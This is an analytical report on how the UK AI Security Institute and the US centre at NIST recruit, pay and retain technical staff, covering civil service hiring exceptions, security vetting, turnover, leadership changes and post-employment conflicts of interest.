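Federal agencies have several ways to add to a salary or exceed the cap. In February 2024, when the American institute was a few months old, OPM encouraged agencies to use some of these for AI specialists. Government Executive (2024) reported that agencies could offer a recruitment incentive of up to 25% of basic pay a year for up to four years of service. On a salary of $197,200, the full incentive would add $49,300 a year, for a total of $246,500.

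The same guidance mentioned relocation payments, and retention payments of up to 25% for an individual or 10% for a group. An agency could also repay $10,000 of a recruit's student loans each year, up to a total of $60,000. For a young researcher with debts, this might be worth more than a small raise. An agency could ask OPM to waive the limits on recruitment, relocation and retention payments if it found them too low.

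Two stronger powers need OPM's approval from the start. Special rates raise pay for a whole category of staff that an agency struggles to recruit. Critical position pay raises it for particular posts that need an extremely high level of expertise, according to OPM guidance reproduced by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Congress created critical position pay in 1990. It normally allows a salary of up to $253,100 in 2026, according to OPM's *Critical Pay Critical Talent and Critical Minerals* (2026).

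Agencies have seldom used critical position pay. In its *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), OPM partly blamed its own rules and approval process, and removed requirements that the law had never imposed. On 29 May 2026 President Trump went further and approved salaries of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts. These posts support national security investment programmes, so the approval does not appear to cover people who test AI models.

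None of these powers is specific to AI. On pay, OPM's memorandum *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology Cyber Artificial Intelligence* mostly directs agencies to tools they could already use for other scarce skills. The special arrangement it describes for AI posts is permission to hire directly, which speeds up appointments but does not raise pay.

| Power | What it allows | Evidence about the centre |
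|---|---|---|
| NIST pay bands | Higher starting pay and performance rises, up to $197,200 | In use: the centre's job notices apply them |
| Recruitment incentive | Up to 25% of basic pay a year for up to four years | Absent from the notice for its agent security team |
| Retention incentive | Up to 25% for an individual, 10% for a group | Use unknown |
| Student loan repayment | $10,000 a year, up to $60,000 | Absent from the notice for its agent security team |
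| Special rates | Higher pay for a category of staff, with OPM approval | Advertised pay stays within NIST's ordinary limit |
| Critical position pay | Normally up to $253,100, with OPM approval | Advertised pay stops $55,900 lower |
| Presidential approval of May 2026 | Up to $400,000 for up to 400 posts | Meant for investment programmes |

There is fairly good evidence that the centre did not use critical position pay or special rates for these posts. The lowest and highest salaries in the February 2026 notice both appear in NIST's ordinary Washington pay chart, so the centre was offering standard pay. The evidence that it offered no recruitment incentives is weaker. In its notice for the agent security team, NIST praised its pay system's "excellent HR flexibilities" and named no incentive, but a manager could still have offered one privately to a strong candidate.

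The centre's budget would have limited its use of these powers anyway. Its $10 million a year would pay about 50 people at the ordinary cap, or 25 at $400,000, with nothing left for benefits, computing or travel.

### Measuring the gap with the labs

Hogarth admitted in 2023 that the British taskforce couldn't match the labs' pay, but he gave no figure for the gap. Its size depends heavily on the post and the city. A new engineer and the head of a safety team would get different industry offers, as would two equally good engineers in London and San Francisco. The fairest comparison is between job advertisements for similar work in the same city, with salary, pension and shares treated separately.

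On salary alone, a London company beats the institute's normal scale if it offers a senior researcher more than £145,000. A company that contributed nothing to a pension would need to offer about £167,000 to match the whole Level 7 package. In San Francisco, a company would have to offer more than $197,200, or more than $246,500 if the centre paid the full recruitment incentive. A candidate comparing these figures with a lab's advertised range should use the part of the range that fits their own experience, since the top may be meant for somebody much more senior.

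Shares have to be considered separately because their value is so uncertain. Anthropic's value has risen 225-fold since early 2023, so shares worth $10,000 then would now be worth more than eleven years of Level 7 salary, before tax and dilution. No plausible government pay scale could have made up for losing even a small early stake.

Researchers who join Anthropic at its 2026 valuation may still receive very large grants, but they cannot expect the gains of the early staff. For the shares to rise 225-fold again, the company would have to be worth about $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A government recruiter might therefore have more success with people who have not yet joined a lab than with those who would have to give up unvested shares (shares an employee has been promised but must stay to collect).

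UK AISI also competes with universities and public research bodies, and its pay compares well with theirs. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for AI and data science, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year research post in security, while UK AISI normally pays technical recruits at least £65,000. This advantage depends on UK AISI's technical allowance, without which its Level 3 staff would earn £40,850, less than the Turing post offered.

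### Whether higher pay would have helped

The Turing comparison is good evidence that the British institute needed something like the allowance. If it had offered junior researchers £40,850, it would have struggled to hire them even from other public institutes, let alone from companies. A further rise might not have brought in many more people, because the salary was already good by academic standards and would still have been below the labs'.

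Some older evidence that flexible pay works comes from the United States. An OPM review found that NIST's pay system had helped it recruit, hire and keep talented staff, according to Nextgov's *NIST Looks to Speed Hiring* (2011). But the system also included faster hiring and more control for managers, so the review cannot isolate the effect of pay. The review also predates the modern AI labs, and improving on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, in 2011 was much easier than competing with OpenAI in 2026.

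Salary does not seem to be the main reason the two institutes differ in size. Their top salaries for researchers differ by about 2%, yet the British institute has over 100 technical staff, while the Associated Press described the American centre as "tiny". The American centre has also had much less money and far more political trouble. The comparison is imperfect, since $197,200 buys less in San Francisco than its equivalent does in London, and American labs may pay more. Even so, a higher cap alone would probably not have given the United States a team of the British size.

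Staff surveys might show whether pay was a problem for those who joined, but the best available one covers the institute's entire former parent department. DSIT reported that in autumn 2024 only 29% of the department's staff gave favourable answers about pay and benefits, the lowest score of any area, while interest in the work scored 87%. This fits the idea that people accept poor pay for interesting work. However, most respondents were ordinary civil servants without a technical allowance, and the survey could not reach anyone who had turned down a job.

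By late 2026, higher pay would not have brought either institute many new staff. The American centre was not hiring, and the British institute listed no open technical research posts on its careers page, though it was still collecting expressions of interest. The British institute may have filled the posts it could afford, in which case higher pay would have improved the quality of future applicants more than it increased the number of staff.

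The best argument for higher pay is that it could attract engineers who have trained frontier models but are not drawn by the mission. Some of them, especially those with children or a mortgage, would presumably accept a public salary of £200,000 but never consider £145,000. Others would stay at a lab for the shares or the computing power whatever a government offered. Nobody has published figures on the size of each group.

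UK AISI had enough money to test higher pay. Raising pay by £50,000 for each of 100 technical staff would cost £5 million a year before employer taxes, or under 8% of its £66 million budget. Paying an extra £100,000 for each of 20 hard-to-fill posts would cost £2 million. The second plan would be better because it would pay for knowledge the institute cannot get elsewhere and leave the rest of the pay scale alone.

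It would also have drawbacks. Those 20 people would earn far more than the director and perhaps twice as much as colleagues doing equally difficult work, such as red-teamers hired from universities. Some colleagues would ask for the same pay, and some of the new recruits might care little about the institute's purpose. The institute could limit both problems by tying the extra pay to a short list of skills, such as experience of large training runs, and testing for those skills before making an offer.

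## Appointing specialists quickly under civil service rules

A government can lose a researcher who is happy with its pay by taking too long to make an offer. UK AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the researchers AISI wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields and expected to start work about a week after applying.

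The Commission gives no source for the one-week figure and names no company, and it may have repeated what the institute said when asking for special treatment. A week would be very fast for a job that involves several technical interviews, and few people can leave their current employer so quickly. But even if companies take longer than that, a candidate who already has an offer from a lab is unlikely to wait months for a government to decide.

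### Why ordinary hiring loses candidates

In an ordinary competition, a department advertises a post, assesses applicants against the published criteria and ranks them by merit. Applicants can complain to the Commission if the department appoints someone out of that order, departs from the advertised process or offers terms it did not advertise. These rules protect against favouritism, but they make it hard to offer an excellent candidate the job before the closing date, because the department has not yet ranked everyone. The department also cannot easily improve its terms when a company makes a rival offer.

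Competitions for senior posts involve more steps. A commissioner chairs most externally advertised competitions at Pay Band 2, the usual grade of a civil service director. Candidates typically take a leadership assessment and a staff engagement exercise as well as an interview. These tests suit somebody who will run a large team of officials, but assessors learn little from them about whether a candidate can build software to test an AI agent.

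In 2024–25, 74% of the successful candidates in competitions chaired by commissioners were already civil servants and 13% came from the private sector, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report (2025). Most of these competitions were for management posts, for which an insider may well be the best choice, so the figures do not show that the process failed. But a similar process would probably have brought UK AISI few people who had trained frontier models.

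Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that standardised panels and name-blind recruitment, which hides candidates' identities from assessors, can make it harder to identify niche technical talent. This is plausible, because the best evidence of a researcher's ability is often published papers and code, which carry the researcher's name.

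The institute did recruit through Civil Service Jobs, the government's usual recruitment website, early on. A January 2024 notice on WiredGov directed applicants there for several research and engineering posts, including one leading evaluations of whether AI systems could escape human control.

### From the legal duty to a class approval

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to select people on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's Recruitment Principles explain how departments must do this. Section 12 lets the Commission exempt appointments from this requirement if the needs of the civil service justify the exemption, or if the exemption allows the civil service to join a government employment scheme. UK AISI relied on the first ground.

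The Recruitment Principles contain ten exceptions, including temporary appointments, secondments and the return of former civil servants. Departments can make many of these appointments on their own authority, but they need the Commission's approval in advance if:

- the post is at Pay Band 2 or above, or its salary reaches the minimum for that band;
- they want to extend or change an appointment at that level;
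- they appointed the same person by exception within the previous 12 months, unless the person is a returning civil servant;
- the fixed term is longer than two years.

The salary rule matters most to UK AISI. The technical allowance can raise a senior researcher's total pay to a director's level. The director's salary range starts at £100,000, so the minimum for Pay Band 2 is probably close to that. Researchers at Level 5 or above would then reach it. Many of the institute's offers therefore need the Commission's approval.

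DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal, and that the posts required specialised skills that could not be found in government. The Commission accepted this, but approving each person separately would still have delayed appointments after the institute had chosen its candidates. The Commission considered 442 such requests between January and November 2025, its chief executive reported in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025).

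A class approval avoids the delay because the Commission approves a number of appointments of a particular kind before the department has found candidates. The department can then make offers without returning to the Commission. A bulk approval also covers several appointments, but the department must already know whom it wants to appoint.

UK AISI's pilot began with a few posts. The Commission set conditions on the type of role and on how the institute recruited for it, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute also had to report details of its appointees regularly so that the Commission could check that it had met the conditions. Once the reports had given the Commission enough confidence, it expanded the pilot and let DSIT make more appointments by exception, an arrangement it called "earned autonomy". By January 2026 it had extended the approach to other organisations,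 which it did not name.

The Commission issued ten class approvals in 2024–25. One allowed Australians to work in Britain's defence nuclear programme for up to five years to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. Another brought digital specialists into government for up to two years. Both involved secondees, who normally have an employer to return to, whereas UK AISI recruits its own temporary staff.

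An international inspectorate could copy this method fairly easily. Its governing board could approve 20 specialist posts and the tests for them in advance, let managers fill the posts, and check the results every few months.

### Fifteen appointments in the register

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* is a public register of people appointed in this way. The edition for April to September 2025 lists 15 appointments at UK AISI, all temporary and all for 24 months. The table groups them by the work their job titles suggest.

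| Type of work | Job titles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Head of Alignment; Research Lead; Senior Research Scientist; Societal Resilience Data Scientist | 4 |
| Research engineering | Lead Research Engineer (Societal Impacts); Research Engineer (two) | 3 |
| Software engineering | Software Engineering Lead; Software Engineering Manager; Software Engineer (two) | 4 |
| Testing, security and coordination | Head of Testing; Chief Information Security Officer; Technical Programme Manager; Technical Engagement Lead | 4 |

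Engineers account for seven of the 15, more than researchers do. The institute introduced professors and well-known lab scientists in its early progress reports, but by 2025 it was using the fast route at least as much for people who build and maintain its tools as for researchers.

The job titles also suggest that many of these posts came under the Commission's rules because of their salary, not their rank. Two are titled just "Software Engineer" and two just "Research Engineer", which do not sound like director-level jobs.

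UK AISI accounts for 15 of the 33 entries. The other 18 are all secondments, including 12 lawyers lent to the Competition and Markets Authority for five to eight months. UK AISI was therefore the only body in the register that had used this kind of approval to hire temporary staff directly.

The terms are probably identical because 24 months is the longest term the two-year rule allows without separate approval for its length. The first terms should end around April 2027, which could increase turnover. To keep someone longer, the institute can ask the Commission for an extension or make the person permanent through a process the Commission has approved.

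Six of the 15 entries are dated 24 October 2025, more than three weeks after the period ended. The date is when DSIT notified the Civil Service Commission, so DSIT may have reported some earlier appointments late. Counting only by notification date gives nine for the half-year. The Commission has since published a table for October 2025 to March 2026, so 15 is not the total number of people appointed this way. If the same six names appear in both tables, adding the tables together would count them twice.

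The register omits people whose names the Commission withheld for confidentiality and people who declined the job after the department had reported them. The second group would be especially useful for judging whether faster hiring worked, because it includes any candidates the institute still lost to a company. The entries also don't include salary, previous employer, nationality or how long recruitment took.

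The register also omits lower-paid staff. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request lists five technical staff appointed to the institute by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024. One was at Grade 7 and four were Senior Executive Officers, both well below Pay Band 2. In August, DSIT had told another requester that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute with skills the civil service then lacked. Appointments like these could easily outnumber the ones in the register.

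The Civil Service Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) lists a research scientist on a 24-month secondment to DSIT, who needed individual approval because of another exception within the previous year. The entry does not mention UK AISI, though the job would fit there. The Commission publishes individual approvals every month but appointments under class approvals only twice a year, according to its *Operational transparency note November 2025* (2025). The public therefore learns later about appointments under class approvals, which are the fastest.

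### What a class approval cannot speed up

The Commission does not say how long UK AISI now takes to appoint somebody, so we cannot tell how close the institute has come to a week. The institute's selection process alone would make a week difficult. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advertisement described six stages. Candidates sent a CV with answers to short questions, had a screening interview, did a technical test at home, discussed the test with a specialist, had a behavioural interview and finally spoke to a senior leader for 30 minutes.

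The institute reviewed these applications as they arrived, so a strong candidate could start the process before the closing date. A well-organised team might complete it in two or three weeks. Dropping the technical test would save time but would be a mistake, since the test is the best protection against hiring someone who interviews well but lacks the technical skill.

Security vetting can take longer, and a class approval doesn't shorten it. Every recruit to the institute needs a criminal record check and baseline clearance before appointment, and the institute strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check. The biology post also required Security Check (SC) clearance, followed by Developed Vetting (DV), a more intrusive check for access to the most sensitive material. Candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years for SC and around ten for DV.

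Wallich described security clearance as lengthy and restrictive, and said it could prevent experts who had not lived in Britain for long from sharing their technical knowledge in classified settings. For the most sensitive posts, vetting probably now causes more delay than the competition rules. The institute can limit the problem by asking for high clearance only where the work needs it, which it says is its policy.

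### The American routes

The American centre has four main ways to bring people in quickly, and only two of them necessarily make the person a federal employee. With direct-hire authority, an agency still has to announce a job publicly, but it can appoint a qualified applicant without ranking the applicants or giving preference to veterans. This removes much of the delay that UK AISI avoided through its exceptions. The job can be permanent, so a researcher does not have to accept a short contract to be hired quickly. However, new federal employees are much easier to dismiss during their probationary period, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) noted.

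A term appointment is a federal job for a limited period, usually one to four years. It suits a project with a clear end or a researcher who wants to return to a university, but the time limit does not in itself make hiring faster.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some nonprofits can lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, which can be extended by two more. Researchers can stay employed by their home institution and keep their salary there, which helps those who would lose money or a tenured post by becoming federal employees. Companies cannot lend staff under the Act, so the centre cannot use it to bring in people who want to stay employed by OpenAI or Anthropic.

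The fourth route is a guest researcher arrangement, which lets someone work with NIST without becoming an employee. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. It did not mention direct hire, term posts or loans under the Act, so it is unclear how much the centre has used them.

These routes became less useful once the centre stopped hiring. According to NIST, the centre's applied systems team still takes part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies. The programme has application rounds in February and August, so a researcher who misses one waits six months for the next. That is acceptable for a visiting scientist planning a year ahead but far too slow for someone choosing between job offers.

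Guest researchers and secondees can bring scarce knowledge without adding to the permanent payroll. But the centre could come to depend on people whose first loyalty is to another employer, and it could lose them when that employer wants them back. A sensible division would be for them to do research and for permanent staff to test companies' unreleased models.

### Nationality and residence

NIST requires US citizenship for employment at the centre. UK AISI tells applicants that it may be able to appoint people of any nationality, even if they do not meet the civil service's standard nationality rules. This rule is much less restrictive, but the residence requirements for security clearance reduce the difference in practice.

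A Canadian researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind in London for six years could join UK AISI. She would normally have lived in Britain long enough for Security Check (SC) clearance, but might have to wait about four more years for Developed Vetting (DV). The American centre could not employ her until she became a US citizen, even if she had spent those six years at a lab in San Francisco, near the centre's office.

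The British rules can also disadvantage British citizens. A Briton who has spent the past decade at a frontier lab in California may have the experience UK AISI wants but not meet the normal residence requirement. An American who had spent the same decade in London would still meet the US citizenship requirement, though some posts might require a separate security investigation.

UK AISI also asks applicants for the biology post whether they are citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. These countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the institute may be checking what sensitive material a recruit could see. A foreign researcher can therefore get a job at the institute and still be unable to do some of its work. The American centre's citizenship rule is simpler, but it excludes many people from the start, including long-term residents with recent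 experience at American labs.

### Merit and openness

Exceptions drew criticism for reasons that had little to do with AI. After a change of government in the summer of 2024, public interest in several appointments led the Civil Service Commission to review the exceptions that departments had made without its approval in July and August. Its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) covered 550 appointments and noted that past political work or donations do not bar anyone from the civil service. This suggests that the concern was partly about political favouritism.

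The Commission was largely satisfied, but it found a few cases in which departments had not properly explained why they could not hold a competition or why they had chosen a particular person. Some had asked for the full two years without saying why they could not hold a competition sooner. The Commission advised departments to keep such appointments short where possible and then fill the posts through full competition.

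UK AISI's appointments do not fit this advice very well. All 15 in the register were for the full 24 months. The review also says that temporary exceptions are for urgent or short-term needs and do not require unusual skills, whereas the institute justified its appointments partly by the scarcity of its recruits' skills. The institute will probably still need software engineers after two years. A separate exception covers highly specialist skills, but departments rarely use it. It accounted for five of the 461 requests the Commission considered in 2024–25.

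This does not make the appointments unlawful or improper, because the Commission agreed to them in advance. But the argument from urgency was stronger in 2024 than it is now. After three years, the institute should be able to predict many of the posts it will need next year.

Owen defended the arrangement, saying it helped departments "not by lowering standards, but by applying the Recruitment Principles with judgement". The Commission based its reply on the interviews, the regular reports and the publication of names. In *Prime Minister*, Thomas-Symonds (2025), a minister, defended exceptions in general, saying that they were a long-established way to bring in talent and that the previous government had used over 9,000 in a year. This defence is weaker because it shows only that exceptions are common.

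Departments made 4,498 appointments by exception in 2024–25, down from 6,977 in 2023–24. But the civil service also hired far fewer people overall, so the share of appointments made by exception stayed at about 7%, and the drop is not good evidence that departments have become more careful.

The Commission's scrutiny is also hard to judge from outside. In 2024–25 it approved 421 of the 461 requests as submitted and rejected only eight. Departments may have asked for advice early and dropped their weaker cases, or approval may be easy to get. The Commission helped design the UK AISI pilot and then presented it as a success, so it is not a fully independent judge of the results. Its separate audit of DSIT's recruitment gave the department a rating of "fair", the second-best of four.

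The Commission has the stronger argument on merit. A process with a technical test, an interview about that test and a behavioural interview probably selects good research engineers at least as reliably as a standard civil service panel. A manager could still favour a friend, but the friend would have to pass a test that other specialists could check.

The criticism about openness is more serious. UK AISI recruited partly by word of mouth in its early days, and people outside those networks may never have known about the jobs. The institute advertised the biology post publicly in 2026, but the register does not show whether it advertised any of the 15 posts from 2025. The Commission could fill this gap in the register with little effort. It already notes in its monthly list when a secondee has come through a fair and open competition, as five of the 19 people in the December 2025 list had.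 It could do the same for temporary staff and include the number of applicants.

The institute could also use the exception to fill a post quickly and then hold an open competition before the 24 months ended. That would follow the Commission's advice, and a researcher who had done the job well would have a good chance of winning. However, she would have to reapply for her own job at a time when a lab might be offering her a permanent one.

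## Keeping staff after they arrive

UK AISI asks many of its researchers to stay for at least two years, and some of its best-known people left after about that long. It is hard to know how typical they were, because the institute does not appear to have published a turnover rate. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that the team had grown but did not give the number of leavers. Ministers' answers to Parliament have dealt with other matters, such as the institute's legal powers (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). A turnover rate for the former parent department would be little help, since most of its staff were ordinary officials.

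### Who has left

Career records and announcements give a partial picture of where departing staff go. The table lists ten people who have left a post at the institute and whose next step is public.

| Person | Post at the institute | Time in post or at the institute | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research programme | About six months | University |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director | A few months | Other projects |
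| Yarin Gal | Research director | Not stated | University of Oxford, where he had kept his post |
| Oliver Ilott | Director | About two years | Promotion within the parent department |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | About two years | Founding a nonprofit |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | About 11 months | GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Nearly three years | Vice-chair of the institute; part-time fellow at Stanford |
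| Peter Wallich | Senior AI risk adviser | Not stated | Constellation Institute, a nonprofit |
| Antony Declercq | Head of institutional strategy | Not stated | RAND Europe, a research organisation |
| Tom Reed | Worked on testing models before release | Not stated | GovAI, a think tank, then 80,000 Hours |

Nitarshan Rajkumar, the researcher who was there before the taskforce had a team, also left the civil service in August 2024. He had worked on government technology policy for two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* mentions one of the institute's early builders, possibly Rajkumar, who has since gone to San Francisco to start an AI company.

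None of the ten went straight to a frontier lab. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who join think tanks and nonprofits tend to get a public biography listing their earlier jobs. RAND's *Antony Declercq* is one such page, and Reed described his career when he introduced himself as a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. An engineer who moved quietly from the institute to OpenAI would be much harder to find. Several of the ten also worked mainly on policy or management, and labs probably compete less hard for such people.

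A fairer sample is the six senior recruits whom the British progress reports introduced between September 2023 and February 2024, because the reports named them before anyone knew how long they would stay. By November 2026 only Chris Summerfield still held a research post at the AI Security Institute. Leung had stayed for nearly three years and Irving for about two, while Krueger and Chowdhury had gone within months. The institute now lists Gal as a former research director. Six people are far too few to estimate a retention rate, and senior scientists have more choice of jobs than most, but the group shows that some recruits leave long before two years and others stay well beyond that.

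### The two-year tour of duty

In a tour of duty, a specialist joins the government for a limited period and expects to return to industry or research afterwards. The clearest sign of this model at UK AISI is its *Cyber Security researcher* advertisement, which uses the 2025 pay scale. In it, the institute asks for people who can work at least four days a week and stay for at least 24 months.

The AI Security Institute asks for less time from its most senior scientists. In its *Research Director* advertisement (2025), it asked for at least 12 months and said that a secondment might be possible. In June 2026 it expected its new chief research officer to stay for at least one year and its new director for at least three. The advertisements for these two posts describe this as an expectation that binds neither side. The institute seems to have decided that a leading scientist would not promise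 more than a year, but that a senior official would find three years normal.

The cyber security advertisement sets a minimum of two years, so a researcher may stay longer, but the appointments of the 15 temporary staff in the Civil Service Commission's register end after two years. Class approvals help the institute replace people quickly, but the short terms mean it has to do so more often.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues for short service in the United States. It argues that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much and probably break federal pay limits. It also argues that AI changes so fast that the most current expertise is usually outside government. On this view, a steady supply of new people is an advantage, because someone who left a lab four years ago knows how companies used to train models.

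The argument about current knowledge applies well to UK AISI. The argument about cost applies less well, because the American proposal is for experts whom the government would call on in a crisis. UK AISI tests models all year, so it has to pay for a full team whether its members stay for two years or ten.

### How many replacements a year

Once an institute has stopped growing, the number of people it must replace each year is the number of posts divided by the average stay in years. If it has 100 technical posts and staff each stay two years, it needs 50 recruits a year. If half the staff stay for a second two-year term, the average stay rises to three years and the institute needs about 33 recruits a year.

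The next table extends this to other shares. Its last column assumes that each recruit loses three months of useful work while learning the institute's tools and getting clearance. The three months is only illustrative, and Developed Vetting alone could take longer.

| Share staying for a second term | Average stay | Replacements a year | Working time lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 50 | 12.5 person-years |
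| A quarter | 2.5 years | 40 | 10 person-years |
| Half | 3 years | 33 | 8.3 person-years |
| Three quarters | 3.5 years | 29 | 7.1 person-years |
| All | 4 years | 25 | 6.3 person-years |

If a quarter of staff stay instead of none, an institute needs ten fewer appointments a year, but going from three quarters to all saves only about four. An institute with high turnover therefore gains a lot from keeping even a few more people.

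The calculation leaves out early leavers like Krueger. If a tenth of recruits leave after six months, and the rest split equally between two-year and four-year stays, the average stay is 2.75 years and the institute needs about 36 replacements a year. Growth has also hidden part of the problem so far, because many of the staff in 2026 had arrived too recently to have finished a two-year term.

UK AISI grew from over 30 technical staff in May 2024 to over 100 in June 2026, a net gain of about 34 a year. It hired somewhat more than that, because it also replaced people who left. Finding the 33 replacements a year in the middle row of the table therefore looks achievable, but the institute would have to keep recruiting at roughly the rate that tripled its staff just to stay the same size.

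The job listings are weak evidence that, by late 2026, the AI Security Institute was losing fewer than 50 technical staff a year, or about one a week. On 12 October 2026 it had eight listings on its job board, four of them general invitations to express interest. By late November its careers page had no open technical research posts. The institute may have been keeping most of its staff, or it may have held back recruitment while the government replaced its parent department.

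Better evidence on renewals should appear in 2027, when the first of the 15 temporary appointments in the register end. The Commission names most of the people whose extensions it approves, so an outsider could count them. That count would leave out staff whose posts had become permanent, but the institute could easily publish the full figure.

### A year of changes at the top

All of the institute's main leaders changed jobs between September 2025 and September 2026. Ilott, the founding director, became interim director general for AI in the parent department, and Beaumont replaced him. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Beaumont had joined the month before, and that the institute confirmed the appointment only after Transformer asked about it. Hersey (2025) reported the news on 24 October in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency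 official as director*, so Beaumont probably started in September.

The institute advertised for a permanent director in June 2026, about nine months into the interim arrangement. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Henry de Zoete took over in August and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. De Zoete had founded a technology company and, as a government adviser, had helped set up the institute, so he knew it well although he had not been promoted from within.

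The technical leaders left in the same months. Irving announced his departure in May 2026. According to Markson, Leung had divided her time between the institute and the prime minister's office since August 2025. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026.

Irving's job would have been hard to hand over even with plenty of notice. He spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases when he arrived. By the end, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI*, he spent 80% of it advising most of the research teams on a wide range of subjects. A new recruit can take over a single team fairly quickly, but needs much longer to learn what every team is doing and where one team's results affect another's work.

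In its June advertisements, the institute planned to divide the top job between two "equal co-leaders". The director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer on scientific direction, technical capability and the impact of research. This division lets the institute hire a scientist with little interest in running government operations and a director who has never published a paper. But two equal leaders can disagree, for example over whether to delay a report that would embarrass an ally, and the advertisements do not explain who would decide.

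The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000, at least £67,500 more than the director could earn. Although its ordinary research scale stops at £145,000, the institute was willing to pay at least one scientist more than its director, and much closer to what a company would pay.

Nobody appears to hold that post. In late November 2026 the AI Security Institute's website listed a director, a chief strategy officer, two research directors, a chair and a vice-chair, but no chief research officer or chief scientist. On 30 November the institute introduced de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as its directors. Burnikell is the chief strategy officer and comes from government. The institute may have found a scientist who had not yet started, or it may have dropped the plan and given Burnikell the second role. In either case, its two public leaders came from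 policy and investment, and the most senior scientists it named were Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda.

This turnover did less damage because the people who left kept ties to the institute. Ilott held the information sessions for candidates for both top jobs, Irving planned to stay on as an adviser, and Leung became vice-chair. Others never left. Burnikell, who once led the research teams as deputy director, has been at the institute from the beginning, and Ian Hogarth is still chair. A new director can therefore ask the people who made most of the early decisions why they made them. Those people are less able to make up for the loss of a chief scientist's or chief technology officer's daily work.

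### Why people leave

The stated reasons for the best-known departures are personal. Irving wrote that he was leaving "for family reasons" to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit for alignment research. The Cabinet Office attributed Leung's decision to "personal circumstances". Neither Irving nor the Cabinet Office mentioned money. Irving called the institute his favourite job to date and had mixed feelings about leaving, so he is a poor example of someone driven out by bureaucracy.

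The institute could perhaps have offered work in California to a researcher whose family wanted to live there. An office like the one it announced in San Francisco in 2024 could keep staff who need to move, although Irving had a new organisation in mind and might have left anyway.

Wallich gave the most direct account of institutional causes when he told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures in the British public sector can frustrate staff. He was speaking about government in general and did not say that promotion was why he left. UK AISI's frozen pay scale could make the frustration worse, because researchers must move up a level to get a substantial rise.

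Security clearance can make a job worse after someone has started it. The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that Security Check clearance usually requires two or more years of residence in Britain, less than the five years stated in its biology advertisement. Even under the shorter rule, a researcher who moved to London for a two-year term would become eligible around the time she was due to leave. She could be excluded from classified discussions of her own results for the whole term. It would be unsurprising if people in that position left early, though no former employee seems to have described doing so.

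Irving thinks other kinds of government friction have eased. He wrote that when the institute used its freedom to produce results, the rest of the government tended to give it more freedom. This is encouraging for retention, since a researcher's third year may be less frustrating than the first. But a chief scientist with access to ministers would notice the improvement sooner than a junior engineer waiting for a laptop or a promotion.

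There is less public evidence about pay and offers from labs than about other reasons for leaving, though these are the reasons most people would expect. No well-known leaver has blamed the salary, but people rarely do so in a farewell post, and those who left for a company may not have written one. An anonymous survey that recorded leavers' next employers and the salaries they had been offered would provide better evidence than more public statements would.

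### Joining a company one has tested

A researcher who tests unreleased models learns things that AI companies would pay for. She may know how several competing companies' safeguards work and where they fail. If she has tested Anthropic's models, a move to OpenAI could raise a conflict of interest even if she never worked on OpenAI's.

In broad terms, Britain's Business Appointment Rules require civil servants who leave to ask for permission to take a new job if they had official dealings with the employer or have commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The government can allow the move, delay it or attach conditions, such as a temporary ban on lobbying. On a plain reading, most of the institute's testers would have to ask before joining a frontier lab. The institute does not appear to have explained publicly how it applies the rules to them.

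The case that has attracted most attention involved someone outside the institute, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest. It asked the AI minister what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company, and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve.

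Those questions also apply to a tester, although Clifford would hold a public post and a company job at the same time, whereas a tester would normally leave one for the other. The risk is probably greatest before she resigns, because someone who hopes for an offer from a company has a reason to soften a finding about its model. A waiting period that begins on her last day comes too late to prevent that. The institute could require staff to report serious job talks at once, and then take them off tests of models from that company and its rivals.

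A long ban on joining a lab after leaving the institute would deter recruits. A Level 7 researcher who waited six months without pay would lose £72,500, and many people from labs would refuse a two-year tour if they could not go back afterwards. A wait of about three months might be a reasonable compromise. By then, some of the models the researcher had tested would have been released, so her knowledge of them would be less valuable. Confidentiality agreements would have to protect the rest of what she knew, including the institute's own methods of attack.

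### What former staff take with them

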